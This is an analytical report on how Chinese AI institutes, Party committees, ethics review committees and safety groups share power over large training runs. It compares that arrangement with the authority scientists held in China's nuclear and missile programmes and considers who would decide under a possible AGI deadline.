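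If the Shanghai laboratory is a public institution whose director works under a Party committee, the academic committees would probably see the proposal first. Zhou says each committee divides resources within its own field, but this run would take chips from every field, so no single committee could approve it. Zhou and the other managers would then prepare a plan showing what the run would cost and which teams would lose their chips.

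The Party committee would decide. If it had seven members and they split four to three, it would normally have to postpone the decision and vote again under the Party constitution's rule on nearly equal votes. Three members could therefore delay the run. If the committee approved the run, Zhou would carry it out.

The city would need to approve the run only if it conflicted with a plan the city had already approved. But if the committee refused, Zhou could take the dispute to the city. Under this system the city would have chosen both the director and the Party secretary, so it could put pressure on either. Under rules like those of 2009, Zhou would have had to involve the committee but not to win its vote.

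At the Beijing Academy, the academic committee would advise on whether the run was worth doing, and Wang and his managers would prepare the plan. The strategic guidance committee would then discuss the plan as a major allocation of resources, and any city officials among its members could object. In Xu, Ding and Liu's model, the council makes the final decision on major research directions, so the academy's council would presumably approve or reject the run.

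The academy's Party secretary could vote only if he or she also sat on the council. The evaluation committee would probably judge the run only after it finished. If the founding companies have seats on the council, some might oppose a model that would compete with their own.

A city that disliked the council's decision could not simply reverse it, but it could cut the academy's funding for the following year or deny it public computing power. If the city wanted the run and the council refused, the city could offer extra money or take the project to another institute. These measures would take longer than a Party committee vote, but a council that depends on the city's money may give in before the city uses them.

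### Weak councils and powerful insiders

In practice these procedures may work badly. Xu, Ding and Liu complain that the founders of state institutes control people, money and property but have no settled way to take part in decisions. Some founders neglect their institutes and others control them too tightly. A city that neglected its institute might learn about the large training run only after it had finished. A city that controlled its institute too tightly might insist on approving every change in how chips are used, though its officials would seldom know enough to judge the change.

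Some councils have the opposite problem because their members are too senior. These are mainly university presidents and members of the national academies, who are too busy to do the work. If the chair is a very senior official, nobody can easily enforce a term limit or assess the chair's performance. The three authors suggest adding a deputy chair or an executive member to do the work. Without such a person, a council that met twice a year could miss a three-month training run that began and ended between meetings.

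The last criticism is that insiders can become too powerful. The members of some councils don't represent the funders, so nobody feels responsible for checking the managers. The Beijing Academy looks especially exposed to this, since the city helps support it but city officials can't sit on its council. The strategic guidance committee should help, but only if the director takes its advice.

Xu, Ding and Liu do not name any institute that has these problems, and they present the academy as a good example of giving scientists freedom within limits. Their evidence for this is thin, because the success they describe in most detail at an institute of this legal form is that of a Beijing blockchain institute, whose spin-off company helped develop a widely used system. That institute's commercial success does not show that the academy's council can restrain its director.

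They also point to Germany's Max Planck Society, which had 85 basic research institutes at the end of 2023. Its highest decision-making body, the senate, includes outside scientists and government observers. A similar arrangement at the Beijing Academy would let the city see what the council was deciding without giving officials a vote, though the rule against civil servants might exclude even observers.

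A weak council leaves more power to the people who work at the institute every day. In a state institute, these include the members of the Party committee, who can meet at short notice to discuss an urgent request for chips. The Beijing Academy's Party organisation has no such formal role, so the director is most likely to gain from a weak council there.

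## What powers AI safety researchers hold

Safety researchers at Chinese AI institutes work below the directors, councils and Party committees that make the largest decisions. They test models, publish results and advise officials, but there is no public sign that any of the main safety groups can stop a training run or a release. The one formal veto in Chinese research rules belongs to ethics review committees, which may or may not include a safety researcher.

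### Where the safety groups sit

| Group | Answers to | Advises officials | Tests models | Can block work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory | Presumably the director, Zhou Bowen | Yes | Yes | No known power |
| Safety researchers at the Beijing Academy of AI | Presumably the director, Wang Zhongyuan | Yes, through the national association | Yes | No known power |
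| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | A department of the city government | Yes | Yes | No known power |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
| Safety staff at Zhipu | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

Shanghai AI Laboratory does its safety research under the SafeWork brand. In July 2025 it published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which reports tests of leading models in seven risk areas and sorts the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached the red zone. Most reached the yellow zone for persuasion, but none did for hacking.

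The laboratory also leads work on Chinese standards for large language models, according to MERICS. This work could give its researchers more influence than any single test would, because a company must meet a technical standard before it can register a chatbot.

There is less information about the Beijing Academy's safety work. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) lists it among the Chinese bodies that evaluate models, along with the Shanghai laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. Some of these evaluations test for answers that could harm China's image, and others test whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. The paper adds that the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear.

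The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance works only on safety and governance. Its founding dean, the scientist Zeng Yi, has warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI could lead to human extinction. The city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises the institute, according to Liu Chao Lab, a research group at Beijing Normal University. The bureau also promotes the city's industry, so the institute answers to officials who want Beijing's AI companies to grow.

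The same description gives the institute the job of connecting safety research with industry self-regulation and government oversight, but mentions no power to inspect a company or halt its work. The institute builds tests, such as the one introduced in *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026). Of the paper's 21 authors, 18 also belonged to a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which suggests that the institute relies heavily on academics with other jobs.

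The China AI Safety and Development Association is probably the safety body least involved in daily laboratory work. It mainly represents China in international talks and advises the government. It debuted in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the government safety institutes that Britain and the United States had announced in 2023. Those institutes test companies' models, but Singer and colleagues found few signs that the Chinese association would do so.

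The association is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy and research groups under the industry ministry, and its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its leaders say the government supports it, which Singer and colleagues find credible, though the exact relationship is unclear. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had apparently hoped to become the national safety institute in 2024. By creating a network, the government avoided choosing between them, and it gave none of them authority over developers.

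The association may lose even its role abroad. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an article in the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, predicts that a new international AI organisation will take over that role.

Among companies, Zhipu, which calls itself Z.AI abroad, has the best-documented safety work. It wrote guidelines for open-weight models with Concordia AI, an independent social enterprise that works on AI safety. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) names three contributors from the company but does not give their posts. In September 2026, Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that Zhipu was releasing its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Safety staff might well ask for a staged release, because it gives a company time to find problems before everyone can use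 the model, but it is unclear who at Zhipu made the decision.

Employees of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report that Zeng helped lead. These companies evidently have staff who follow AI safety, but the list of contributors does not show whether any of these employees could delay a launch.

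### Who decides when a model crosses a red line

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and have since produced a second version. The framework is voluntary, and the two organizations hoped other developers would follow it. Its "yellow lines" are early warnings that call for stronger protection and more oversight, and its "red lines" mark unacceptable risk. One red line concerns models that make it easier to obtain and spread harmful biological agents. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or release, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

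It is unclear who at the laboratory would impose those restrictions. A researcher's test may show that a model has crossed a red line, but someone with authority has to accept the result and order the work to stop. A voluntary framework does not change who runs an institute, so Zhou would most likely make that decision, or the Party committee would if the laboratory has one that decides major matters. Either could also question the test or ask for a different red line.

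Concordia AI has no authority over developers. Its newsletter reported in August 2026 that several models had crossed a "key threshold" on the platform it uses to monitor risks, but developers could ignore this finding.

Safety staff at American developers often have more written rules to rely on. The policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* commonly include conditions for halting development and some internal oversight. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that such policies should also specify who makes each decision and who checks it, because strong governance can help keep competition from gradually weakening safety practices.

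### Ethics review, the one formal veto

China's general rules on ethics review took effect in December 2023. Ten national bodies issued them, including the science ministry and a committee of the Central Military Commission. According to CSET's translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), an organisation that works on AI must have an ethics committee if its research involves sensitive ethical questions. Projects that may pose ethical risks need the committee's approval before they start.

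The committee must have at least seven members, including specialists in the relevant science, people with a background in fields such as ethics and law, both men and women, and some people from outside the organisation. The rules do not specify how many must be outsiders. Members serve renewable terms of up to five years.

The committee can approve a project, ask for changes or refuse it, normally within 30 days. At least five members must attend, and a decision needs the votes of two thirds of those present. If seven attend, approval takes five votes, so three members can block it. If only five attend, two members can block it.

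Approval and refusal both need a two-thirds majority, so a divided committee may not reach a decision. Without approval, the organisation still can't lawfully start the project and can face penalties if it does. On paper, this gives a small group of worried members a great deal of power over a project that has not started.

Safety researchers have much less power over a project once the committee has approved it. The committee can still suspend or end the project, but this probably takes two thirds of the votes too, so three members of a seven-person committee could keep it going. Follow-up reviews may be a year apart, and a training run can finish before the next one. Between reviews, the project leader must report any change in the risks. A safety researcher who thinks the leader is hiding something can report a violation to the institute or to the government department that oversees it,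 but a report does not stop the run.

The industry ministry consulted on separate rules for AI in August 2025. It adopted them on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review*, and published them two weeks later with nine other government bodies. The rules are in force on a trial basis.

Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes a full translation, says that all organisations developing AI must set up an ethics committee. This may overstate the requirement, because the article it summarises refers back to the 2023 rules, which require a committee only for organisations doing sensitive research. An organisation without a suitable committee can send its project to a government-supervised review centre.

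Reviewers must consider whether an AI project benefits people, treats them fairly and protects their privacy. They also ask whether users can control the system and intervene, and whether the developers have an emergency plan. A committee that feared losing control of a powerful model could reject the project on these grounds. But the rules set no limit on how capable a model may become, so the committee would have to decide for itself whether a model is too capable.

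Some AI projects need a further review by outside experts. The national list covers three kinds of project:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations where safety or health is at risk.

A large general-purpose model probably belongs on this list because of its possible influence on public opinion. The expert panel has at least five leading specialists in the field, as well as experts in areas such as ethics and law. It includes nobody from the committee whose decision it is checking. Two thirds of the whole panel must agree on an opinion, and the institute's own committee then makes the final decision based on that opinion.

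Outside experts see a project only after the institute's committee has approved it, so they can advise against the project but can't overturn a refusal.

A project is exempt from this outside review if it must already go through another official procedure that covers ethics, such as the registration of generative AI services. Most public chatbots are probably exempt. A model that a laboratory trains only for its own use does not need to be registered as a public service, so the exemption might not apply. Ethics review may therefore be the only formal Chinese procedure that can stop such a model before training begins.

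How often anyone uses it this way is unclear. In May 2026 the industry ministry started a pilot programme in selected provinces, and its tasks include helping organisations to set up ethics committees, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Some AI developers may therefore still lack a working committee. The law firm Zhong Lun points out that officials look for an active committee when a company registers an algorithm. This gives companies a practical reason to create a committee, but no reason to want a strict one.

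### Refusing the institute's own main project

If Shanghai AI Laboratory wanted to use most of its chips for one very large model and its ethics committee had doubts, the committee could lawfully refuse to approve the plan. The 2023 rules require the laboratory to ensure that the committee can work independently, and they allow penalties for anyone who obstructs it. The laboratory could appeal only to the same committee.

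The laboratory could avoid ethics review more easily than it could overturn a refusal by the ethics committee. Under the 2023 rules, the project's leader applies for review if a risk assessment shows that the project needs it. The committee writes the method for these assessments, but a leader who describes the model as a routine improvement on the last one may never have to apply.

The laboratory also provides the committee's staff, offices and money. The rules do not specify who chooses the members, but presumably the laboratory's leaders do. The rules also set no minimum term, so a director could appoint people for a year at a time and replace those who caused trouble. Most members would probably be the director's employees. Members from outside the laboratory have less to lose, but many will come from universities and institutes that work with it.

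Ethics committee members who belong to the Party can also face conflicting duties. If the laboratory's Party committee has already approved the project as a major matter, Party discipline requires them to carry out that decision, but the ethics rules require them to judge the project independently. They might find it easiest to approve the project with conditions.

Appealing to the government may not help the committee much. Most institutes apply to their provincial-level authorities for the outside review, while central state-owned companies and institutes directly under central bodies apply to a ministry, according to China Electronics News. If the Shanghai laboratory belongs to the city, the city would organise the expert panel for a project it may also be funding. The city, or one of its departments, would probably also investigate a complaint that the laboratory's leaders had pressured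 the committee.

Under the 2023 rules, the panel should take account of the needs of technological development and the actual state of Chinese science. It could use this provision to justify approving almost any project that the leadership considers a national priority.

Institutes that share a project may recognise one another's ethics reviews, which offers another way around a difficult committee. If Shanghai's committee hesitated, a partner institute's approval might be enough. The 2023 rules present this as a way for partners to coordinate ethics management, and it is unclear whether an institute could use it to bypass its own committee.

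The rules also provide for emergency reviews, which normally take no more than 72 hours. These are meant for events like a sudden public safety crisis, and the 2023 rules forbid lowering standards because of an emergency. A political deadline would not obviously count as an emergency. If officials decided that it did, a committee would normally have at most three days to review a model planned over months.

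An ethics committee could refuse its institute's main project, but it probably wouldn't. It is much more likely to delay the project or add conditions, particularly if two or three members are willing to withhold their votes. No ethics committee in China is publicly known to have refused a large AI model.

### How scientists reach the leadership

Safety researchers can also try to persuade the people above their institutes. The most prestigious occasion for this is a study session of the Politburo, the group of about two dozen leaders at the top of the Party. An expert gives a lecture, and Xi Jinping then makes a speech, part of which appears in the state media.

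Gao Wen lectured the Politburo at a session on AI in 2018. He is a Party member and the founding director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, a government-funded AI institute. In 2021 he wrote an influential paper warning that AGI could be catastrophic if its development went unchecked, according to The Wire China. Because the paper came after the lecture, it doesn't show what he told the Politburo about these dangers.

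The Politburo held another session on AI in April 2025, with a lecture by Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University. Xi called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Singer and colleagues thought that a recent speech by Xi, probably this one, was a sign that the experts behind the China AI Safety and Development Association might be influencing the leadership. This is weak evidence, because Xi had already asked for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI at the 2018 session, more than six years before the association existed. His 2025 proposals were more specific, however.

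Expert committees offer a less visible but more regular route. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises the State Council, chaired a science ministry committee that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including that AI should always remain under human control. Zeng Yi sits on the national committee for AI governance and, according to BrainCog's website, became chair of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' ethics committee for information technology and AI in 2021.

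Zeng's post on the Academy's ethics committee could bring him closer to decisions than a seat on an advisory body would, though it is unclear whether the committee reviews individual projects. He may no longer hold the post. The World Internet Conference report listed him in November 2026 at Renmin University and his Beijing institute but did not mention the Academy.

Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has unusual personal standing. Xi sent him a public letter of praise in 2024. That year Yao evidently felt able to warn publicly about advanced AI, saying at an official conference in Shanghai that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

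### Influence without authority

The best argument that these insiders matter is that their concerns have spread. In the late 2010s only a small group of Chinese scientists worried about catastrophic risks from AI. By July 2024 the Party's Central Committee had set a goal of establishing a system for supervising AI safety. In September 2026 China's AI regulator warned about loss of control and the use of AI in biology, according to Concordia's newsletter.

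AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* draws on Matt Sheehan's work on Chinese regulation to give a plausible explanation of how researchers influence the rules. In this account, academics, journalists and company researchers follow the international debate and bring its ideas into rulemaking. The article also argues that the state has no settled view of very powerful AI, which leaves more room for outside ideas. A scientist who helps draft a standard may affect every company that has to meet it, without having authority over any of them.

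But several of these examples look weaker on closer inspection. The official explanation of the Central Committee's 2024 goal mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, which have little to do with AI escaping human control. The 2023 rules on generative AI dealt mainly with politically sensitive content. Singer and colleagues also suspect that the government supported the association mostly to gain a place in international discussions, while economic growth remained its priority at home.

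Advisers also depend on leaders, who decide whom to invite to a study session and whether to act on what they hear. Under the 2023 rules, the science ministry doesn't have to follow even the national ethics commission's advice, though it should listen to it on important matters.

The evidence therefore suggests that scientists influence official language and, to some extent, new rules. There is no known case of them influencing a decision about a particular model. Their influence is also slow. The idea of catastrophic risk took years to reach Party documents, while a laboratory can train a model in a few months.

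Zhou Bowen and Gao Wen, scientists who run institutes, could each probably delay a training run simply by not proposing it. They would also understand the technical reasons for a delay better than most officials. Zhou wants to build AGI and has called for a larger share of AI investment to go to safety research. Gao, who heads a large laboratory, has written about the dangers of AGI.

This makes a safety-minded director more powerful than any of the safety groups. But the director also has to produce results, and may find it hard to judge the risks of a model on which the institute's reputation depends. If Zhou halted such a project, he would be using his authority as director rather than any special power over safety. Whoever appointed him could replace him with someone who would restart it.

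## Scientists and Party authority in China's nuclear and missile programmes

In late 1962 China's leaders approved a plan to test an atomic bomb within two years, and the test took place on 16 October 1964. Party leaders chose the goal and controlled the money and people, but scientists had considerable authority over how to build the bomb, and engineers could delay a step for technical reasons. This authority depended on a few powerful leaders, and it collapsed when Mao Zedong turned against much of the Party leadership in 1966.

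Most accounts of these programmes come from participants or official historians, who had little reason to record warnings that their superiors ignored.

### What the Fourteen Articles changed

The Party's leaders decided to develop atomic energy, including a bomb, at a meeting on 15 January 1955. Chen Yue (2025), a historian at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, explains in *Tackling Crucial Scientific and Technical Research Tasks Guaranteed by National System* that the national science plan of 1956 included the bomb but mentioned only peaceful uses of atomic energy.

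The Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for rapid growth through mass effort, brought politics much further into laboratories from 1958. Party committees and branches set research targets, started and dropped projects, and sent researchers to political meetings and manual work. A campaign to involve everyone in atomic science led to new institutes in Xi'an, Wuhan and Guangzhou. The main institute, the Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing, had 377 scientific and technical staff at the end of 1956, and in early 1960 its graduate staff alone numbered 1,884. It then lost nearly 2,000 employees during the famine years, most of them to new nuclear sites. In 1961 and 1962 officials merged many of the scattered institutes.

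China could not sustain this waste once Soviet help ended. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal and vice-premier in charge of science and military technology, warned Mao in July 1960 that the Soviet Union had stopped sharing defence technology. He argued in Nie (1960), *Report by Nie Rongzhen to Mao Zedong Regarding Science and Technology (Abridged)*, that this pressure could push China to rely on its own scientists.

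A year later Nie obtained the Central Committee's approval for the Fourteen Articles, a set of draft rules for natural science institutes. The rules made producing results and training scientists an institute's main task. Researchers were to have at least five days of a six-day working week for research. Scientists were to settle scientific disputes through debate, and officials were not to attach political labels to either side.

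The articles left the Party committee in charge of the institute, as is the case in most state institutes today. They mainly limited the Party branches in individual research departments. The branches were now to support the work instead of directing it, so a branch secretary who wanted to cancel an experiment had to persuade someone higher up.

Nie's motive seems to have been practical. The scientists no longer had Soviet advisers, and they could not produce the results he needed if they spent their days in meetings. Ministries, which had previously just handed institutes a research question, also began sharing the technical background and working out the plan with the scientists, according to a passage Chen quotes from an edition of the physicist Qian Sanqiang's letters.

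The articles were Party policy, so the Party could abandon them at any time. In 1977 Deng Xiaoping argued that Mao had endorsed them in the early 1960s. Deng was then trying to restore the standing of intellectuals and had good reason to claim Mao's support, which defenders of the articles still needed.

### A commander and a designer

The defence ministry's missile academy divided authority between two chiefs. The chief designer headed the technical line of command, which ran down through the designers of each system and subsystem. The chief commander headed the administrative line and provided people, money and materials on schedule.

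Suppose an engine designer wanted another month of tests. The chief designer would judge whether they were necessary, and the commander would have to find the time and the test stand. It is unclear who had the final say if the commander refused to move the launch date. The academy's Party committee stood above both lines, so the dispute would presumably have gone there first and then to Nie.

The academy began to apply the system consistently in 1962, the year its first missile of Chinese design failed in flight. Erickson (2015), in *Puppies Who Climbed Out of the River*, calls the system highly effective. He points out that the worst problems in weapons development came before 1962 and during later political campaigns, when officials crippled or abolished it. The timing is consistent with his view, but it isn't enough to isolate the effect of the two chiefs, because other things changed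 too. For example, China's engineers were more experienced by the mid-1960s, and the famine had ended.

Evan Feigenbaum argues in his 2003 book *China's Techno-Warriors* that the weapons programmes gave experts more freedom than the rest of the planned economy did, and that the programmes' leaders later brought this way of working into civilian technology policy.

JPRS's *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), an American government translation of an official Chinese history, describes an administrator settling a technical question in the nuclear programme. In March 1964 officials and experts met to choose how to make the first bomb's large explosive parts. Engineers had developed and tested two methods. Liu Jie, the minister in charge of the nuclear industry, approved of both but pressed for a quick decision in favour of an injection technique because time was short.

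Some people belonged to both lines. Qian Sanqiang was a physicist and Party member who directed the Institute of Atomic Energy and served as a vice-minister in Liu's ministry. A scientist in that position could raise an objection inside the ministry without waiting to be asked, and he also shared responsibility for meeting its deadline.

### The two-year plan

The people running the bomb project proposed the date for the test. In September 1962 Liu and two senior colleagues, Li Jue and Wu Jilin, reviewed the research and suggested a test within two years. They thought the winter of 1964 was possible, but only under what the official history calls "rigid conditions". By the time of the review, scientists had spent more than two years on the theory and understood fairly well how the bomb would work.

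The Beijing Institute of Nuclear Weapons discussed the proposal for a week. It then listed the buildings, staff and equipment it would need and accepted the schedule on condition that it got them. On 10 October its leaders sent a report to Nie, the ministry and Luo Ruiqing, who headed the office for defence industry. The plan had five stages and allowed 15 months for the technical design and 21 months for all preparations and the test.

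The ministry sent its two-year plan to the central leadership. Mao approved it and told everyone to cooperate. The Politburo then created a Central Special Committee under Premier Zhou Enlai. The 15 men on it were Zhou, seven vice-premiers, including Nie and Luo, and seven ministers, including Liu. None of the 15 was a working scientist. At its second meeting, on 29 November, the committee put the atomic bomb ahead of other advanced weapons.

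The committee's main advantage was that it could give orders to every ministry the project depended on. It could move people, materials and money, and it checked whether others were keeping to the plan. A weapons institute that needed a part from another ministry's factory no longer had to bargain for it alone.

Scientists had more influence one level down. The weapons institute formed four technical committees, and Wu chaired the one for product design. Leading scientists chaired the other three: Wang Ganchang for non-nuclear tests, Guo Yonghuai for the field test, and Peng Huanwu for the neutron source that would start the chain reaction. The official account shows no role for the institute's own Party committee in these technical choices. Political authority reached the scientists mainly through ministers and generals.

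In November 1963 the scientists successfully tested a smaller version of the bomb's whole explosive system. The uranium plant produced its first suitable material in January 1964. On 6 June the scientists set off a full-size version without nuclear material, and by 19 August workers had assembled the bomb. A week of rehearsals followed at the end of August at the test site in Xinjiang.

Zhou let the test commanders at the site, General Zhang Aiping and the vice-minister Liu Xiyao, choose the final date of the explosion. In his *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong, et al.* (1964), written on 11 October, he told Mao and other leaders that everything was ready and that the two men would pick a time between 15 and 20 October according to the weather and report back. A delay beyond 20 October would presumably have needed Zhou's approval.

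### When an objection caused a delay

One engineer had the most direct power to stop the bomb test. The bomb's detonators had to fire at almost exactly the same moment, and the team did not fully trust the device that triggered them, so engineers added a manual stop. For a few seconds before the explosion, someone had to watch a meter and press a button if the voltage was wrong. Yu Daguang (2009), an engineer who took part in the programme, recalls in *China's Initiation of the Nuclear Weapon Project* that the more nervous members of the team did not dare to take the job. Hui Zhongxi, who had led the development of the device, finally agreed to do it. The voltage was good and the test went ahead.

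In another case, before China's first air-dropped nuclear test in May 1965, engineers were preparing to vibration-test a bomb packed with explosives, with all its detonators in place. Someone noticed that its casing carried an electric charge. Long Wenguang, who was in charge, immediately stopped work and ordered most of the team to leave while a few people looked for the cause. They found that shoes rubbing on a dry rubber mat had generated static electricity. The team fixed the problem and finished the test. Long didn't need permission from Beijing to stop work, and nobody is recorded as having questioned his order.

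Concern for a bomber crew probably contributed to a longer delay. China tested the principle of a hydrogen bomb on 28 December 1966. Yu writes that a full-power test could have followed soon, but the bomb needed a parachute to give the aircraft time to get away. The test took place on 17 June 1967. The parachute can't account for the whole delay, because the JPRS translation shows that scientists were still completing the full bomb's theoretical design in February. Yu doesn't say who agreed to wait, but for a test this important it was probably the Central Special Committee.

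One type of warhead had a much longer delay after the early tests. Parts made from a new material broke down in storage, and engineers had to develop and test them again, which postponed approval of the design by several years. An official review meeting accepted the new parts only after long storage trials.

During a rehearsal for the May 1965 air drop, interference disabled one of two vehicles meant to receive data from the bomb. Engineers searched for the source but ran out of time, and the test went ahead on schedule. They failed to relay a planned signal and missed a neutron measurement they wanted. About a year later, one of them found the likely source of the interference, an amplifier on the aircraft that the crew had not switched off.

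The Central Special Committee also accepted a serious danger to the public when it approved the launch of a missile with a live nuclear warhead across Chinese territory in October 1966. It did so because engineers had no other quick way to show that the warhead would work after re-entering the atmosphere. To address concerns about the risk, the committee required precautions, including the temporary evacuation of more than 10,000 people from the flight path. Nie took command of the test, which succeeded.

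In these cases, people close to the equipment could stop a dangerous operation for hours or days, but only senior leaders seem to have been able to accept a long delay or a large public risk.

### How the protection failed

The Fourteen Articles did not end political attacks on science. In *破而不立，欲速不达*, Hu Huakai (2020) describes three waves of campaigns against "bourgeois" ideas in the natural sciences, in the early 1950s, the late 1950s and the Cultural Revolution. The Central Committee tried to stop the attacks in 1956 and again in 1961, with limited success.

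The Cultural Revolution, which Mao launched in 1966 against supposed enemies inside the Party, also removed many of the people who had protected the scientists. Luo Ruiqing had already fallen from power in late 1965. Another member of the Central Special Committee, Marshal He Long, died in custody in 1969. Scientists who had relied on such men had no one else to appeal to, because no court or independent body enforced the articles.

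Some scientists died as a result. Yao Tongbin, who directed the missile programme's materials institute, died in June 1968 after members of a political faction beat him. Zhao Jiuzhang, a leading figure in the satellite programme, killed himself that October.

The political leadership still protected some projects. Yu recalls a rule that barred participants in the October 1966 missile test from discussing their views on the Cultural Revolution. The hydrogen bomb test succeeded the following June, when many other institutions had stopped working.

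The submarine reactor programme fared worse, even though the Fourteen Articles had promised scientists uninterrupted time to work. Builders broke ground on a land-based prototype in September 1965, but two years later they had finished only the earth and stone work for its main building, and none of the programme's 14 main laboratories was complete. In August 1967 the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, sent a special letter calling for cooperation. Work sped up only after Mao ordered troops to help with construction in July 1968, and builders finished the reactor in April 1970.

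Even at the end of the Cultural Revolution, demanding authority for experts was politically dangerous. Ji Guang's 1976 article on laser research, *批判"科研要走在前头"的反动谬论*, attacked Deng for arguing that research should "go in front". Ji revived a 1957 charge that people who said laymen could not lead experts were denying the Party's leadership. A scientist who objected to a project on technical grounds could face the same accusation.

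### How far the comparison with AI goes

Everyone in the nuclear programme knew that success meant a bomb that exploded, and instruments could measure the explosion. Yu writes that the scientists were also confident because other countries had already built nuclear weapons. AGI has no agreed definition, so officials who ordered it by a certain date would still have to decide which system counted. Anyone who wanted to meet the deadline would then have a reason to choose an easier definition.

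The hydrogen bomb is a slightly better comparison, because Chinese scientists did not know how to make one when they began. In February 1965 the weapons institute planned to find the basic principle first and hoped for a test in 1968. Researchers proposed several approaches and spent months comparing them by calculation. By November they had a promising design, and a meeting chaired by Wu adopted it but continued an older line of work in case the new design failed. The institute dropped the older work only after the successful test of December 1966. Officials set the goal but left much of the search to the scientists, though the scientists did know that a hydrogen bomb was possible.

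China's nuclear programme was spread across many organisations, as AI work is now spread across many companies. More than 30 institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences took on over 300 supporting projects. Jiang Xiaosheng (2025), in *科技举国体制在“两弹一艇”研制中的实践、特点与启示*, counts five groups of contributors, including universities and local organisations. However, one institute designed the weapons, and every contributor belonged to the state.

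State control made it much easier to move people and computing power. Between 1959 and July 1965, the Institute of Atomic Energy sent 914 scientists and engineers to other parts of the nuclear industry. In January 1965 the ministry transferred its group of hydrogen bomb researchers to the weapons institute. The Academy also guaranteed the atomic bomb project time on its 104 computer, then the fastest in China. Work on nuclear power, medicine and agriculture stopped or shrank once weapons took priority.

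A private AI company would find such a transfer of resources much harder to accept. Its engineers can resign, and its owners may need the same chips to serve paying customers. The state could still put heavy pressure on the owners or take control of the chips, but it would first need a substitute for the cooperation it could simply order under the planned economy.

Safety objections would also be harder to judge in an AI programme. Nuclear engineers could measure the voltage of a trigger or the charge on a casing. A premature explosion would have set back the programme as well as killing people, so those who wanted to meet the deadline had their own reasons to listen. None of the recorded Chinese cases involved a scientist delaying the bomb because it was likely to work. A researcher who warned that an AI system might escape human control could not point to an equally simple measurement,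 and might be objecting to the abilities the programme was meant to create.

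## Who would decide under an AGI deadline

China's central leadership has not publicly set a date for AGI, and its current five-year plan mentions AGI in only half a sentence. If it did set a date, the order would probably come through a Party commission on science and technology created in 2023. It is much less clear what would happen to a safety warning that put the date at risk. Officials might filter it out, the leadership might use it to order everyone to stop, or companies, cities and ministries might bargain over it without anyone clearly making a decision.

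### What Beijing wants from AI

Chinese leaders have mostly treated AI as a way to strengthen the economy and the armed forces. RAND reported in 2025 that they were aiming for an AI industry worth $100 billion by 2030 and more than $1 trillion of extra value in other industries. Officials can work towards these targets by putting AI into factories and hospitals, without anyone building AGI.

At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for China to use the whole-nation system to mobilise resources for AI and to give priority to applications, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). National mobilisation for AI is therefore already official policy, but AGI is not its stated purpose.

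The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the government released in March 2026, runs to 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments from Stanford University, the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. AGI appears in one clause, where the plan encourages several kinds of AI research "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI" (EUCLERA's translation). The plan sets no date, budget or lead organisation for this exploration.

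Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that handles many tasks without necessarily matching people at them. A commenter in an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, pointed out that the term has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017. Another replied that a five-year plan matters more because provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on it. That may be true in general, but the AGI clause sets no target, so there is little to assess leaders on.

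Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, noted that the government's annual work report for 2026 didn't mention AGI. She thinks officials see it as a worthwhile long-term pursuit but don't want to stake everything on it. The plan also lists a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" among its brain research projects, again without a date.

The plan's most urgent language, a call for "unconventional measures", applies to fields such as chips, machine tools, basic software and advanced materials, where China depends on foreign suppliers. The plan does not list large AI models among these fields.

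Xi did not mention AGI in his speech to the World AI Conference in July 2026. The clearest statements that it will arrive soon come from below the top leadership. In Shanghai Observer, the Fudan University professor Gao Qiqi wrote that the main schools of thought agree AGI is arriving quickly, and that the boldest forecasts put it in 2026 or 2027. He was explaining a Shanghai policy document and cited AGI as a reason for better governance rather than as a goal for the city.

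An AGI programme could be kept secret, as the atomic bomb programme was, but it would need the private companies that now build China's best models, and it would be hard to stop their investors, suppliers and staff from talking.

### The commission that could give the order

An AGI deadline would be a major national policy, which only the Central Committee may formally decide. In practice, the Politburo Standing Committee, the few men at the top of the Party, would probably decide based on a proposal from the Central Science and Technology Commission.

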